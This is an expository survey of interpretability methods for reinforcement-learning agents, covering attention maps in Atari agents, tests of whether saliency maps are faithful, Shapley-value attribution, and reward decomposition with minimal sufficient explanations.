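The maps usually marked the player, the enemies and the score display. In Ms. Pac-Man and a similar maze game, Alien, attention also moved along the corridors the player could take next. When a ghost was on one path, attention moved to another path or the agent took a different route. Mott and colleagues interpret this as forward planning. The maps fit that interpretation, but they would also fit an agent that had only learned to check corridors for ghosts before entering them.

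The researchers call another pattern a "trip wire". In Space Invaders, the agent attended to a spot on each side of its ship and moved away when a bullet crossed either one. Unlike the perturbation methods, an attention map can mark an empty spot that the agent relies on being empty.

Mott and colleagues checked whether the agent was responding to what it attended to by pasting an extra fish into the images from Seaquest. The fish came from the left at the start of the episode, which never happened in training. The agent attended to it, moved towards it and fired. The shot couldn't destroy the fish because it existed only in the images. The agent then turned back and fired again.

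### Does the bottleneck cost points?

Across 57 Atari games, the attention agent's median score was 407% of human level, compared with 285% for a similar agent without attention or memory. But it scored higher than that agent in 26 games, lower in 26 and the same in five. In Ms. Pac-Man it scored 443% and the other agent 196%, but in Battle Zone it scored 2% compared with 152%, and in Chopper Command 12% compared with 5,885%.

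A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer asked how attention could make an agent so much worse, since the agent could always spread its weights evenly. Mott and colleagues replied that equal weights would blur the screen. They also thought that learning from delayed rewards might be harder, because the agent must already be attending to the right place to connect a reward with its cause. Another reviewer asked whether the maps gave any clue to why the agent failed in these games, but Mott and colleagues did not answer this in their reply.

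### Checking the maps against the agent

Mott and colleagues tested whether the agent needed the dim cells in its attention maps. They set every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero, rescaled the rest and let the agent play. Its scores were 88% of the original in Breakout, 89% in Ms. Pac-Man, 98% in Space Invaders and 116% in Seaquest, all within about one standard error of no change. The agent could therefore do without the dim cells, but this test can't show which of the bright cells it needed.

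They also applied the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues to the attention agent. In their Ms. Pac-Man example, the regions that affected the choice of action matched one of the attention maps, and the regions that affected the value estimate matched another map that reached further along the corridors. Two different methods therefore gave similar results. The comparison also showed that a bright region may affect the agent's value estimate much more than its next move, which the attention weights alone could not show.

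### Simpler masks for existing designs

Other researchers have added attention to standard agents without using queries. *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2019) modifies Rainbow, a DQN-family agent. The modified agent, RS-Rainbow, calculates two importance maps over a 7 by 7 grid of image features. It multiplies the features by each map and adds the results cell by cell. The features keep their positions, so the later layers receive a reweighted grid instead of a short summary. This restricts information much less than the bottleneck in Mott and colleagues' agent.

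Yang and colleagues take the highest-scoring cell in each 7 by 7 map and use gradients to find the pixels that affect its score, because enlarging the map would locate objects badly. The resulting region, which they call a gaze, can be up to 36 pixels wide on a screen 84 pixels wide, and they acknowledge that it can't pick out individual objects.

In Enduro, one gaze followed the player's car and the other usually followed the cars ahead. When the agent had about 13 cars left to overtake that day, the second gaze moved to the counter at the bottom of the screen. Once the agent had met the target, both gazes settled on the flags that mark success, and the agent stopped driving because overtaking more cars would earn nothing. In smog, the second gaze drifted off the road, and the agent sometimes crashed. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't test them by changing the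 counter or the flags.

RS-Rainbow beat Yang and colleagues' own run of Rainbow in seven of eight games and tied in Pong. The largest relative gain was in Space Invaders, from 3,001 to 19,670 points. But Rainbow's developers had reported 18,789 points for that game, so most of the gain came from a weak comparison run.

In *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues gave an actor-critic agent separate masks for its policy and its value estimate. Their Mask-Attention A3C calculates each cell's weight independently with a sigmoid, a function whose output is between 0 and 1. The weights don't have to add up to 1, so a mask can cover the whole screen or almost none of it. In Ms. Pac-Man, the value mask covered the whole maze at first and shrank as the pellets disappeared, while the policy mask covered Ms.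 Pac-Man's surroundings and some of the remaining pellets.

The agent with both masks had a higher mean score than the unmodified agent in four of six games and a lower one in Breakout and BeamRider. It was the only version that learned to surface for oxygen in Seaquest, where its mean score was 6,702, compared with 2,728 for the unmodified agent. These figures come from the best of five training runs for each version, so they don't show how reliably the masks help.

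Itaya and colleagues also inverted the policy mask, replacing each weight $M$ with $1-M$. The mean score fell by more than 90% in every game, and in Ms. Pac-Man it fell below the score for random moves. This shows that the agent needs its mask, but the test is crude. The later layers had never received inverted features in training, and almost any severe disturbance might have ruined the agent's play. A comparison with shuffled masks would have been more informative.

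### Putting the mask on the right object

Each attention weight belongs to a cell of the feature grid, and it can be hard to tell which part of the screen that cell represents. Convolutional layers usually examine overlapping windows, so several cells can contain information about the same object, and enlarging the grid to the size of the screen can put the area of high attention beside the object. Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, found such shifts in the maps of Mott and colleagues. In Space Invaders, one map was shifted to the upper left of the enemies and another to the lower left.

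The Interpretable Feature Extractor begins with convolution windows that don't overlap, so each cell describes its own block of 6 by 6 pixels. Two small layers calculate one score per cell, and a softmax turns the scores into a single mask. The network applies the mask before using ordinary overlapping convolutions, which learn more efficiently. If it applied the mask after those layers, the mask's cells would no longer correspond to separate blocks of pixels.

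Pham and Cangelosi added the extractor to a version of Rainbow and trained it on 57 Atari games. The median score was 157% of human level, compared with 140% without attention and 146% with attention on overlapping windows. Their table calls these figures means, but they are almost certainly medians, because a few very high scores make Atari means much higher. Using the non-overlapping layers without the later convolutions gave 134%. On six games, the new agent's mean was 1,970%, compared with 1,797% for the published scores of Mott and colleagues. That comparison is weak evidence about the two kinds of attention, because the agents also used different learning algorithms.

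The researchers judged the masks clear in all 57 games, however well or badly the agent played. They ran no user study and did not alter the parts of the screen the masks marked. A mask that sits exactly on an enemy is easier to read than a displaced one, but this doesn't make it better evidence that the enemy affected the action.

### Attention with names attached

Even an accurately placed bright patch has no label, so *Learning to Explain* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) tried to connect each patch with a concept that people recognise, such as "player", "ball" or "opponent". Its agent, Concept-PPO, divides the screen into patches and uses one attention stage to suppress irrelevant ones. A second stage calculates how strongly each remaining patch matches each concept. The resulting picture shows each concept in a different colour.

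The concepts get their meanings from human annotators, who marked which patches of some game screens an agent should consider and which concept each patch showed. Ji and colleagues trained a separate network to produce such labels for new screens. While the agent learned to play, a penalty pushed its attention towards these labels. Concept-PPO scored 18% to 76% higher than ordinary PPO in five of six Atari games and slightly lower in Pong, although each score is an average of only five test episodes.

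Ji and colleagues asked 30 people which concepts mattered in three games and which ones each kind of map highlighted. For each question, they listed the concepts that more than half the participants chose, then divided the number of concepts on both lists by the number on either. Concept-PPO scored the maximum of 1 in Pong and Space Invaders and 0.67 in Battle Zone. In each game, more than 70% of participants preferred it to gradient maps, blur maps and the maps of Mott and colleagues. But the preference question defined a good explanation partly as one that connects regions with the predefined concepts, which none of the other maps was designed to do.

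Because the training rewards agreement with people, that agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness. The agent's equations give a more specific reason for doubt, because the screen affects the action only through each concept's average weight over all the patches. If the weights only labelled patches, moving the ball up the screen would not change these averages, and the agent could not tell whether to move its paddle up or down. It must therefore encode the ball's position in differences between the weights, which someone who sees a patch coloured "ball" cannot decode.

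### A high weight is not yet a reason

All these designs require training a new agent, so they can't explain one that is already in use. A developer could train a copy with attention, but the copy might play differently, as the results in Battle Zone show. The advantage of these designs is that the attention map comes from the calculation that chose the action, whereas a saliency map is a separate estimate. Researchers still build agents this way. For example, the driving agent in *FLEET* (2026) has one set of attention weights that follows the area right around the car and another that follows the distant track.

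But a high weight on a region doesn't show that the region changed the action. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) point out that a cell contributes its weight multiplied by its value. In the example with three cells, suppose that the ghost's value has a length of 0.01 and the pellet's a length of 1. The ghost then contributes 0.94 × 0.01, or about 0.009, and the pellet contributes about 0.05. The map would show a bright ghost and a dim pellet, although the pellet contributes about five times as much. Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in the language model BERT, where punctuation and separator marks had high weights but little information came from them.

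Multiplying by the value corrects only the first step, because the later layers may not use a large contribution, or may use it only to estimate the return. A change elsewhere in the network may not show in the attention map at all. *STAR* (2026) altered the internal state of a robot-control network while it was choosing actions. The attention maps looked much the same, and the share of attention on the object in the robot's task barely changed.

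## Do attention maps show what really drives the agent?

People usually use the bright regions of an attention map to say what the agent is doing, such as aiming at a tunnel or keeping away from a ghost. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, checked how often researchers test such claims. In 90 papers that cited the main methods for making maps, including built-in attention, they found 46 claims about agents that used a map as evidence. All 46 took brightness to show what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also used it to explain the agent's behaviour. Only three of the claims came with any further experimental evidence.

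In one of those three cases, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route. They placed an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent went past without eating it. The untested claims include Greydanus and colleagues' conclusion that their Pong agent had memorised a winning shot, and Yang and colleagues' explanation of why their Enduro agent stopped driving. The count is a little harsh because it leaves out Mott and colleagues' test, in which they pasted fish into Seaquest. Some claims could hardly be tested. One was that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could disprove that.

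### Testing an interpretation by changing the game

Atrey and colleagues recommend that every interpretation state which objects are bright, what the agent has therefore learned to represent, and what behaviour this leads to. In this form, the popular story about Breakout is that the bricks are bright, so the agent has learned to recognise a half-finished tunnel, and it moves the paddle to send the ball there. If this is right, the bright region should move when the tunnel moves.

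They moved the tunnel using Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher set the position of every object. Toybox changes the state of the game and then draws the screen as usual, whereas blurring a patch of the screen changes only the picture. The change still has to preserve the feature the claim is about. Mirroring the tunnel preserves it, but moving the player alters many relevant things at once, so the result would be hard to interpret.

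Researchers trained actor-critic agents without memory on two games and made gradient, blur and object attention maps for each. In Breakout, they shifted the bricks sideways. The tunnel through the bricks became dimmer on the map when it moved left and brighter when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. The brightness therefore depended on where the tunnel was, and the agent did not consistently attend to tunnels.

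This is good evidence against the popular explanation but weaker evidence against the map, because an agent that had learned about tunnels only where it usually digs them would produce the same result. The researchers also compared only the maps and did not measure how often the agent hit the ball towards the moved tunnel.

The other game was Amidar, in which the player must cover every corridor of a maze while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright as the player on the attention map, so Atrey and colleagues tested whether the agent used the score to guide its route. They altered the display in four ways: resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps, replacing it with a random number at similar intervals, fixing it, and making it count down from 3,000. Every alteration changed how much reward the agent collected, usually because the agent died early, but the brightness of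 the score hardly changed. The resets and random numbers did the most damage to the agent's play.

For the object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, but its table shows that all are significant except the one for the fixed score. All of them are weak, since even the strongest accounts for less than 8% of the variation.

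Changing the score changed how well the agent played, so the map correctly marked the score as important. But the brightness did not show how the agent used the score, or which changes would make the agent play worse.

Their last test also used Amidar, where enemies seemed to become brighter on the maps as they approached the player, which would suggest that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. But over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the object maps showed no consistent relationship between distance and brightness. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations were all between −0.06 and 0.04. The blur maps fit the original impression somewhat better, since nearer enemies were moderately brighter in ordinary play, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. This relationship mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies.

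Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't establish an explanation without other evidence. Huber and colleagues object that when a hypothesis fails this kind of test, it's unclear whether the map was wrong about the agent or a person misread a correct map. Misreading seems more likely for the Amidar score. To find out whether the maps themselves are at fault, researchers need tests that don't involve interpretation.

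### Randomising the agent's weights

Adebayo and colleagues devised one such test for image classifiers in 2018. The researcher replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output, and makes a new map after each step. If the map still looks the same, it mostly reflects the picture, perhaps by marking edges, rather than what the network learned.

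Huber and colleagues applied the test to five perturbation methods: the blur method, SARFA, RISE, LIME and occlusion. Occlusion covers a small patch of the screen with a plain colour and records how far the chosen action's Q-value falls. The tests used DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite, with 1,000 screens from each game. Most of the maps changed a lot, as they should. LIME's maps kept a similar pattern of edges, probably only because LIME divides the screen into the same groups of pixels whatever the weights are.

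The blur method did worse. Its maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, even though that layer turns the network's features into Q-values. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference. Measuring the change for only the chosen action, instead of adding up the changes for all actions, largely fixed the problem.

A short calculation helps to explain why. Let $h$ be the features that reach the output layer and $W$ the weights of that layer. Altering a patch changes the features by $\Delta h$, and the blur method's score is $\tfrac12\lVert W\Delta h\rVert^2$. If $W$ contains independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, the average score for an agent with $n$ actions is

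$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\lVert W\Delta h\rVert^2\right] = \tfrac12\, n\,\sigma^2\,\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2$$

With a random output layer, the map tends to show how much each patch disturbs the features from earlier layers. A trained layer's map can look similar, because a large disturbance usually changes some of the Q-values whatever the weights are. The change in a single action's Q-value depends much more on that action's weights.

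This test can only rule methods out. A map that changes along with the weights may still mark the wrong regions.

### Deleting and inserting the marked pixels

Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with older methods using deletion and insertion, two tests of whether the brightest pixels in a map are the ones that matter most. Deletion removes those pixels first, while insertion starts with a hidden frame and uncovers them first. *Explaining Neural Networks Using Attentive Knowledge Distillation* advises against using deletion alone, because an accurate map and a completely wrong one can get the same deletion score.

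Some researchers also retrain the network after removing pixels. *Gradient-based feature-attribution explainability methods for spiking neural networks* points out that a retrained network can learn to manage with very few inputs, so its accuracy shows which pixels could be informative. Researchers can find out which pixels the original network relies on by testing it without retraining.

Huber and colleagues used only insertion, since deletion is so similar to the way perturbation methods make their maps. They uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, and took the area under the resulting curve as the score. They measured the chosen action's Q-value and, separately, its advantage, calculated as its Q-value minus the average over all actions. They also hid the pixels in two ways, with black and with random noise. These are the average scores in Ms. Pac-Man, where higher is better:

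| Map | Q-value, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, black | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion with grey | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA with black | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Blur method | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

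Occlusion is best for the Q-value and SARFA for the advantage, but only if the colour used to make the map suits the way the test hides pixels. When the test hides pixels with noise, the versions of both methods that use black score lower than a random map. Switching occlusion to grey and SARFA to blur reverses the pattern. The researchers had compared 4,918 combinations of settings using this same kind of test, so careless settings are not to blame. The results also vary widely between screens and games. In Breakout, LIME did best on most measures. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps beat all the methods in their original settings when the researchers measured the advantage with noise.

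Huber and colleagues conclude that none of these methods can identify the most relevant region in general. Each method measures something narrower. The background in Ms. Pac-Man is black, so covering a ghost with a black patch effectively removes it. With black patches, SARFA therefore shows which objects' presence mattered to the agent's choice of action, and occlusion shows which objects' presence mattered to its estimate of how well it would do.

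### Frames the game could never produce

Atrey and colleagues raise a more basic objection to all these alterations. The game would never display a blurred patch or a screen full of noise, and training did not determine how the agent should respond to one. A large change in the agent's output may therefore show that the patch mattered, or only that the image was unfamiliar to the agent.

The benchmark gives some reason to take this seriously. Huber and colleagues noticed that their agents sometimes gave a completely hidden frame a higher value than the real one. They divided each Q-value by the Q-value of the complete frame, so every curve ends at 1. The average of 3.08 in the table therefore means that the agent must have given some partly uncovered frames much higher Q-values than the complete one. This may be because the pixels that raise the Q-value are uncovered first, which leaves the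 ghosts hidden until the end. So a high insertion score can come from partly hidden frames that the agent values more than the real one.

Setting the game's state, as in Toybox, avoids impossible frames, but few environments allow it. Another approach is to fill in the hidden information with values from situations the agent meets.

### Behaviour, outcome or prediction?

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) take this approach in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. They also argue that earlier work often left unclear what a feature was supposed to be important for. A feature can affect how the agent behaves, the return it actually gets as a result, or the return someone would predict for the agent.

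Their method gives each feature a Shapley value, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory. Imagine revealing the features one by one and noting how much each changes the result. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. With only two features, an arrow and a distance, the arrow's share is

$$\phi_{\text{arrow}} = \tfrac12\big[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{distance})\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\text{arrow}) - v(\text{neither})\big]$$

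where $v$ is the result when only the features in brackets are known.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that follows road signs. The sign at the first junction points right and gives the distance as 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and gives 2 miles. The car follows both arrows and reaches its destination. It could also have turned left at the first junction and taken a route of the same length, but a wrong turn at the second takes it off the map. The car loses 1 point for each turn and earns 10 for arriving, so the expected return is 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second.

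Suppose the car uses only the arrow and turns at random if the arrow is hidden. At the first junction, seeing the arrow raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1, so the arrow is credited with 0.5 and the distance with nothing. The arrow has no effect on the outcome there, because both roads lead to a return of 8. At the second junction, a car that couldn't see the arrow would get 9 half the time and −1 the other half, an average of 4. The arrow therefore adds 5 points.

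Suppose an observer predicts the car's return from the sign. Without seeing the sign, the best guess is 8.5, the average return across the two junctions. Either "right" or "10 miles" alone identifies the first junction and lowers the guess to 8, so the two features share the difference of −0.5 equally.

| | First junction: arrow | First junction: distance | Second junction: arrow | Second junction: distance |
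|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Outcome (expected return) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Prediction (estimated return) | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first arrow determines which way the car turns but doesn't affect how well the car does. The distance helps predict how well the car does, although the car never uses it.

The same feature can even score positively or negatively depending on what is being explained. Beechey and colleagues trained an agent on a version of Mastermind with a two-letter code made of As and Bs. The agent guessed AA and learned that one letter was correct, which left AB and BA. This clue guided the next guess and improved the expected result, so it scored positively for behaviour and outcome. It scored negatively for prediction, because the clue "none correct" would have identified the code at once. In noughts and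 crosses against a perfect opponent, a prediction map is blank because a good agent draws from every position. No square helps to predict the return, even when the agent must block a line or lose.

These distinctions help in interpreting ordinary saliency maps. A map of the actor's output shows what affects the agent's behaviour, while a map of the critic's estimate, or of a single Q-value, shows what affects a prediction. When the critic's map in Breakout marks a tunnel, it shows that the tunnel affects the return the agent expects, but this isn't evidence that the agent is aiming at it. Neither map shows how the information affects the actual outcome. Measuring that requires altering the information while the agent keeps playing, as in the Amidar score experiment.

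But avoiding impossible inputs can give credit to features the agent doesn't use. Beechey and colleagues mainly fill in a hidden feature by averaging over the situations the agent meets that match the visible features. The car meets "10 miles" only where the arrow points right, so if the arrow is hidden, it can be inferred from the distance. The distance then gets half the credit for the turn even if the car's program never reads it. Filling in the arrow from any situation, regardless of the distance, correctly gives an unread distance a score of 0, but it also tests the car on signs that don't exist, such as one pointing left with 10 miles to go. Those signs are probably acceptable to someone who wants to know what the network computes, but not to someone who wants to know what information its behaviour reflects.

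The exact calculation is also impractical for Atari screens. The paper's largest example, a 16-square Minesweeper board, already has 65,536 possible subsets of known squares. An Atari agent typically receives frames of 7,056 pixels, so the calculation would need to be approximated.

### Comparing many maps at once

Measuring hundreds of maps reduces the risk of choosing a handful of frames that fit a story. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared agents' maps with where expert players look. They trained 540 PPO agents on six Atari games and made maps with the blur method. For the human data, they used eye-tracking recordings of players who had enough time to look at each frame properly. Because agents reach situations that experts avoid, they trained a network on these recordings to predict where an expert would look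 in any frame.

Agents trained the same way with different random seeds had very similar attention maps, with an average correlation of 0.92. The correlation between the agents' maps and human gaze was 0.17 before training, because even an untrained network responds to conspicuous shapes, and rose to 0.32 during training. The similarity is still modest, but the trained agents' maps resembled human gaze more than they resembled maps of movement or of visually conspicuous features.

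Guo and colleagues also report an average correlation of 0.81 between an agent's similarity to humans and its score over the course of training. Any two quantities that improve with training will be correlated, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. They avoid this problem when they compare different learning algorithms, where the correlation was 0.63 across five games. Even so, attending to the right things may not have caused the better agents' higher scores.

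Changing the discount factor had a more specific effect. In Breakout, agents with $\gamma = 0.9$ relied mainly on the ball, while agents with $\gamma = 0.9999$ relied mainly on the display of remaining lives, which matters much later. Agents with $\gamma = 0.99$ relied on both. Changing this one setting changed the maps in a way that makes sense, but nobody hid the display to see whether the far-sighted agents would play worse.

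They then looked at 100 frames per game from just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' maps were less like human gaze than usual, and one agent's map didn't mark an enemy that a person would have watched. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps were more like human gaze than usual, and in one frame the agent ran into a ghost that its map had marked. Guo and colleagues interpret the first pattern as a failure to perceive the danger and the second as a failure to act correctly on it. This is a reasonable way to decide which failures to investigate, but greater similarity doesn't prove that the agent perceived the danger as a person would, because a ghost next to Ms. Pac-Man may attract attention from almost any player, good or bad. The blur maps also add up the effects on all actions, a formula that did poorly when Huber and colleagues randomised the output layer. Guo and colleagues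 accept that causal conclusions need experiments like those of Atrey and colleagues.

Beylier and colleagues designed their attention profiles, published in November 2025, partly to answer that criticism. They use the same frames throughout training, so any change in the profile must come from the agent's weights. They also compare agents that differ in one respect and check whether differences in attention go with differences in behaviour. Their recoloured bricks in Breakout were one such check.

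Another study used a version of Pong with two balls. Hitting the second ball earned a reward in one variant but nothing in the other. With 50 agents per variant, the profiles separated the two groups almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation). The researchers then gave 20 agents from each group 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball that was brighter on their maps, and swapping the balls' colours made no difference. Agents that had never earned anything from the second ball still gave it some attention and sometimes played it, which their scores would not have revealed.

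The evidence from a simulated arm is less direct. The arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a screen. Agents relied more on the sensed position of their joints than on vision, and Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were. They trained new agents with buttons that moved by 10 centimetres, and these agents paid significantly more attention to the buttons. The new agents also scored far worse, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4 for the original agents, so the two groups differed in more than attention. Moving the buttons for the original agents would have been a better test of memorisation.

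The examples of the bricks and the two balls show that saliency maps can support conclusions about what an agent relies on, provided that researchers measure many maps and then test the agent's behaviour. This is consistent with Atrey and colleagues' position, because the behavioural test provides evidence for the hypothesis drawn from the maps. However, the conclusions are limited to what a profile can measure. Beylier and colleagues add up brightness object by object, and they acknowledge that this makes relationships such as distance and speed hard to capture. For example, a profile could show that an Amidar agent relies on enemies, but not whether it relies on how close they are.

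## How can an agent show which rewards it expects?

A Q-value combines the rewards an agent expects after an action, of every kind and from every future time step, into one number. Reward decomposition splits this number by type of reward. A later method, temporal reward decomposition, splits it by when the agent expects each reward.

### One Q-value for each type of reward

The person who writes a reward function usually has several reasons for giving or taking away points. An ordinary agent never learns these reasons, because it receives only the total. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018) had the programmer label each reward with a type and trained the agent to estimate a separate Q-value for every type. In their example, an agent has 100 steps to collect fruit on a grid where lightning can strike at random and end the game.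 Each fruit earns 2 points and a lightning strike subtracts 1. There are nine types of reward, one for each of eight fruit locations and one for lightning.

The agent still tries to maximise the total. Let $C$ be the set of types and $R_{c,t}$ the reward of type $c$ at time $t$, so that the ordinary reward is the sum of these parts. The Q-value then splits in the same way:

$$q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k \sum_{c\in C} R_{c,t+k+1}\right] = \sum_{c\in C}\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k R_{c,t+k+1}\right] = \sum_{c\in C} q_{\pi,c}(s,a)$$

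All the averages start from state $s$ and action $a$. The middle step works because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when the terms depend on one another. But the separate averages add up to the right total only if they are all computed for the same policy $\pi$.

### Why each part has to follow the overall policy

During training, the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives a reward $r_c$ of each type and arrives in state $s'$. For each type, it moves its estimate $Q_c(s,a)$ towards

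$$r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a')$$

where $a'$ is a next action. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, showed that the choice of $a'$ determines whether the parts are any use as an explanation.

The Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), which other researchers had designed to speed up learning, uses the best next action for each type separately. Each part therefore predicts what the agent would earn if it cared about nothing else. Decomposed SARSA uses the next action of the agent as it explores, including its random moves. Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ), the method that Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend, uses the action with the highest total:

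$$a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_{c\in C} Q_c(s',a')$$

Suppose an agent can go through a gate and then pick up either a coin worth 10 points or a gem worth 9, but not both. It can also take a path that leads to a coin worth 6 and a gem worth 6. Without discounting, the gate is worth 10 points and the path is worth 12. The three methods would give these estimates:

| Method | Gate: coin | Gate: gem | Gate: total | Path: total |
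|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 10 | 9 | 19 | 12 |
| Decomposed SARSA, 10% random moves | 9.5 | 0.45 | 9.95 | 12 |
| drQ | 10 | 0 | 10 | 12 |

In HRA, the coin estimate assumes that the agent will take the coin, while the gem estimate assumes that it will take the gem, so the agent goes through the gate expecting 19 points and gets 10. With decomposed SARSA, the agent correctly chooses the path, but its estimate for the gate includes a gem that it would pick up only by accident. That part of the explanation is false once training ends and the random moves stop. Exploring less during training would not solve the problem, because the agent needs to try inferior actions to learn what they are worth, and an explanation has to compare the chosen action with them.

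Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that drQ's estimates converge to the correct value for every reward type under the usual conditions for Q-learning, such as trying every action in every state infinitely often. The usual proof relies on each update bringing the estimates closer to a fixed target. This doesn't hold for the individual reward types early in training, because the action with the highest total keeps changing, but the researchers showed that it holds after a finite number of updates. The proof covers agents that store their estimates in a table. For larger problems, the researchers adapted DQN to output a Q-value for each reward type, but this version, drDQN, has no such guarantee.

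They tested the methods in Cliffworld, a grid with cliffs, gold, treasure and a monster. The grid is small enough that the correct values can be calculated exactly. Both drDQN and the neural-network version of SARSA learned the best route, and their final estimates were almost exactly right, so this experiment shows no harm from SARSA's random moves. HRA failed, and its estimates stayed far from what its policy earned. In the square directly below the treasure, the HRA agent kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. Its separate Q-values showed why. Going up would collect the treasure and end the episode, whereas any other move seemed to leave time to collect both the gold and the treasure. This comparison came out the same way at every step, so the agent never collected either.

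Later researchers have still used HRA for explanations. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* found that an HRA agent learned a driving task about as well as an ordinary agent. This is reassuring about its driving, but doesn't show that each part correctly predicts the rewards the agent will receive.

### Comparing two actions

A contrastive explanation answers why the agent took one action and not some particular alternative, called the foil. The reward difference explanation (RDX) subtracts the foil's Q-value from the chosen action's Q-value for each type:

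$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

A positive difference is a reason for the chosen action $a_1$, and a negative one is a reason for the foil $a_2$. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example from the Atari game Gopher, with one type of reward for the gopher and another for the ground. Moving left has Q-values of 0.882 for the gopher and 0.683 for the ground, while moving left and firing has 0.486 and 0.730. The differences are +0.396 and −0.047, so the agent prefers to move left without firing because it expects more reward from the gopher, even though it expects slightly less from the ground.

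This is easy to understand with two types of reward, but with ten a person may not know where to look. Erwig and colleagues therefore also proposed the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), the smallest set of gains that outweighs all the losses. Juozapaitis and colleagues added a matching set of losses, which shows why each of those gains is necessary.

Suppose one action beats another by 6, 4 and 1 points on three types of reward and loses by 5 and 2 on two others. The total disadvantage is

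$$d = 5 + 2 = 7$$

The gain of 6 alone is not enough to justify the choice, but the gains of 6 and 4 together are, since they total 10. These two gains form the positive half of the explanation, called MSX⁺, which leaves out the gain of 1. A program can find this set by adding gains from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds $d$.

To find the losses, take the sum of the selected gains and subtract the smallest of them:

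$$v = (6 + 4) - 4 = 6$$

Without the gain of 4, the remaining advantage, $v$, would be 6. The negative half of the explanation, MSX⁻, is the smallest set of losses whose total exceeds $v$. The loss of 5 is too small alone, but 5 and 2 total 7, so the explanation must include both. If it showed only the loss of 5, the gain of 6 would seem to be enough, and a reader would not see why the explanation included the gain of 4. If the losses had been 6.5 and 0.5, the total would still be 7, but the explanation would need only the larger one.

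This example shortens the explanation by just one item. The reduction was much greater in the fruit game, where a single type of reward was enough in the vast majority of comparisons that Erwig and colleagues made. For example, one fruit gave moving right an advantage of 0.14 over moving left, against total losses of about 0.12. When they compared moving right with moving up, three fruits gave an advantage of 0.22 against losses of 0.20. With such narrow margins, a small error in the estimates could change which reasons the explanation includes.

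Limiting the question to two actions also keeps the answer short. The minimal explanations that Khan and colleagues introduced in 2009 had to show that an action was better than all the alternatives at once, which can take longer because different alternatives can be worse for different reasons. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer*, a 2026 survey, still presents the pairwise explanations of Juozapaitis and colleagues as the way to use decomposed rewards.

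### What the parts revealed about a lunar lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues also applied reward decomposition to Lunar Lander, in which an agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it safely. They split the reward into eight types, including a bonus for landing and penalties for crashing and using fuel. Some of the eight were shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning, such as points for getting closer to the landing pad and penalties for high speed.

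The researchers expected the crash penalty to matter most when the agent was near the landing pad. But the MSX for firing the main engine there instead of doing nothing consisted of the shaping rewards for speed and distance. They found similar results at other points in the flight and concluded that the shaping rewards almost entirely governed the agent's decisions. That would matter to a developer, who wants a safe landing and added the shaping rewards only to help the agent learn.

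A small difference between the crash penalties expected for two actions could also mean that the choice of move hardly affects the risk of crashing, rather than that the agent gives the risk little weight. The two Q-values differ only in the first move, so if the agent can correct a single poor move and still land safely, the crash penalty will be nearly the same for both actions and will cancel out in the subtraction. The undivided bars for each action would help to separate the two readings, because they show how large a crash penalty the agent expects in either case.

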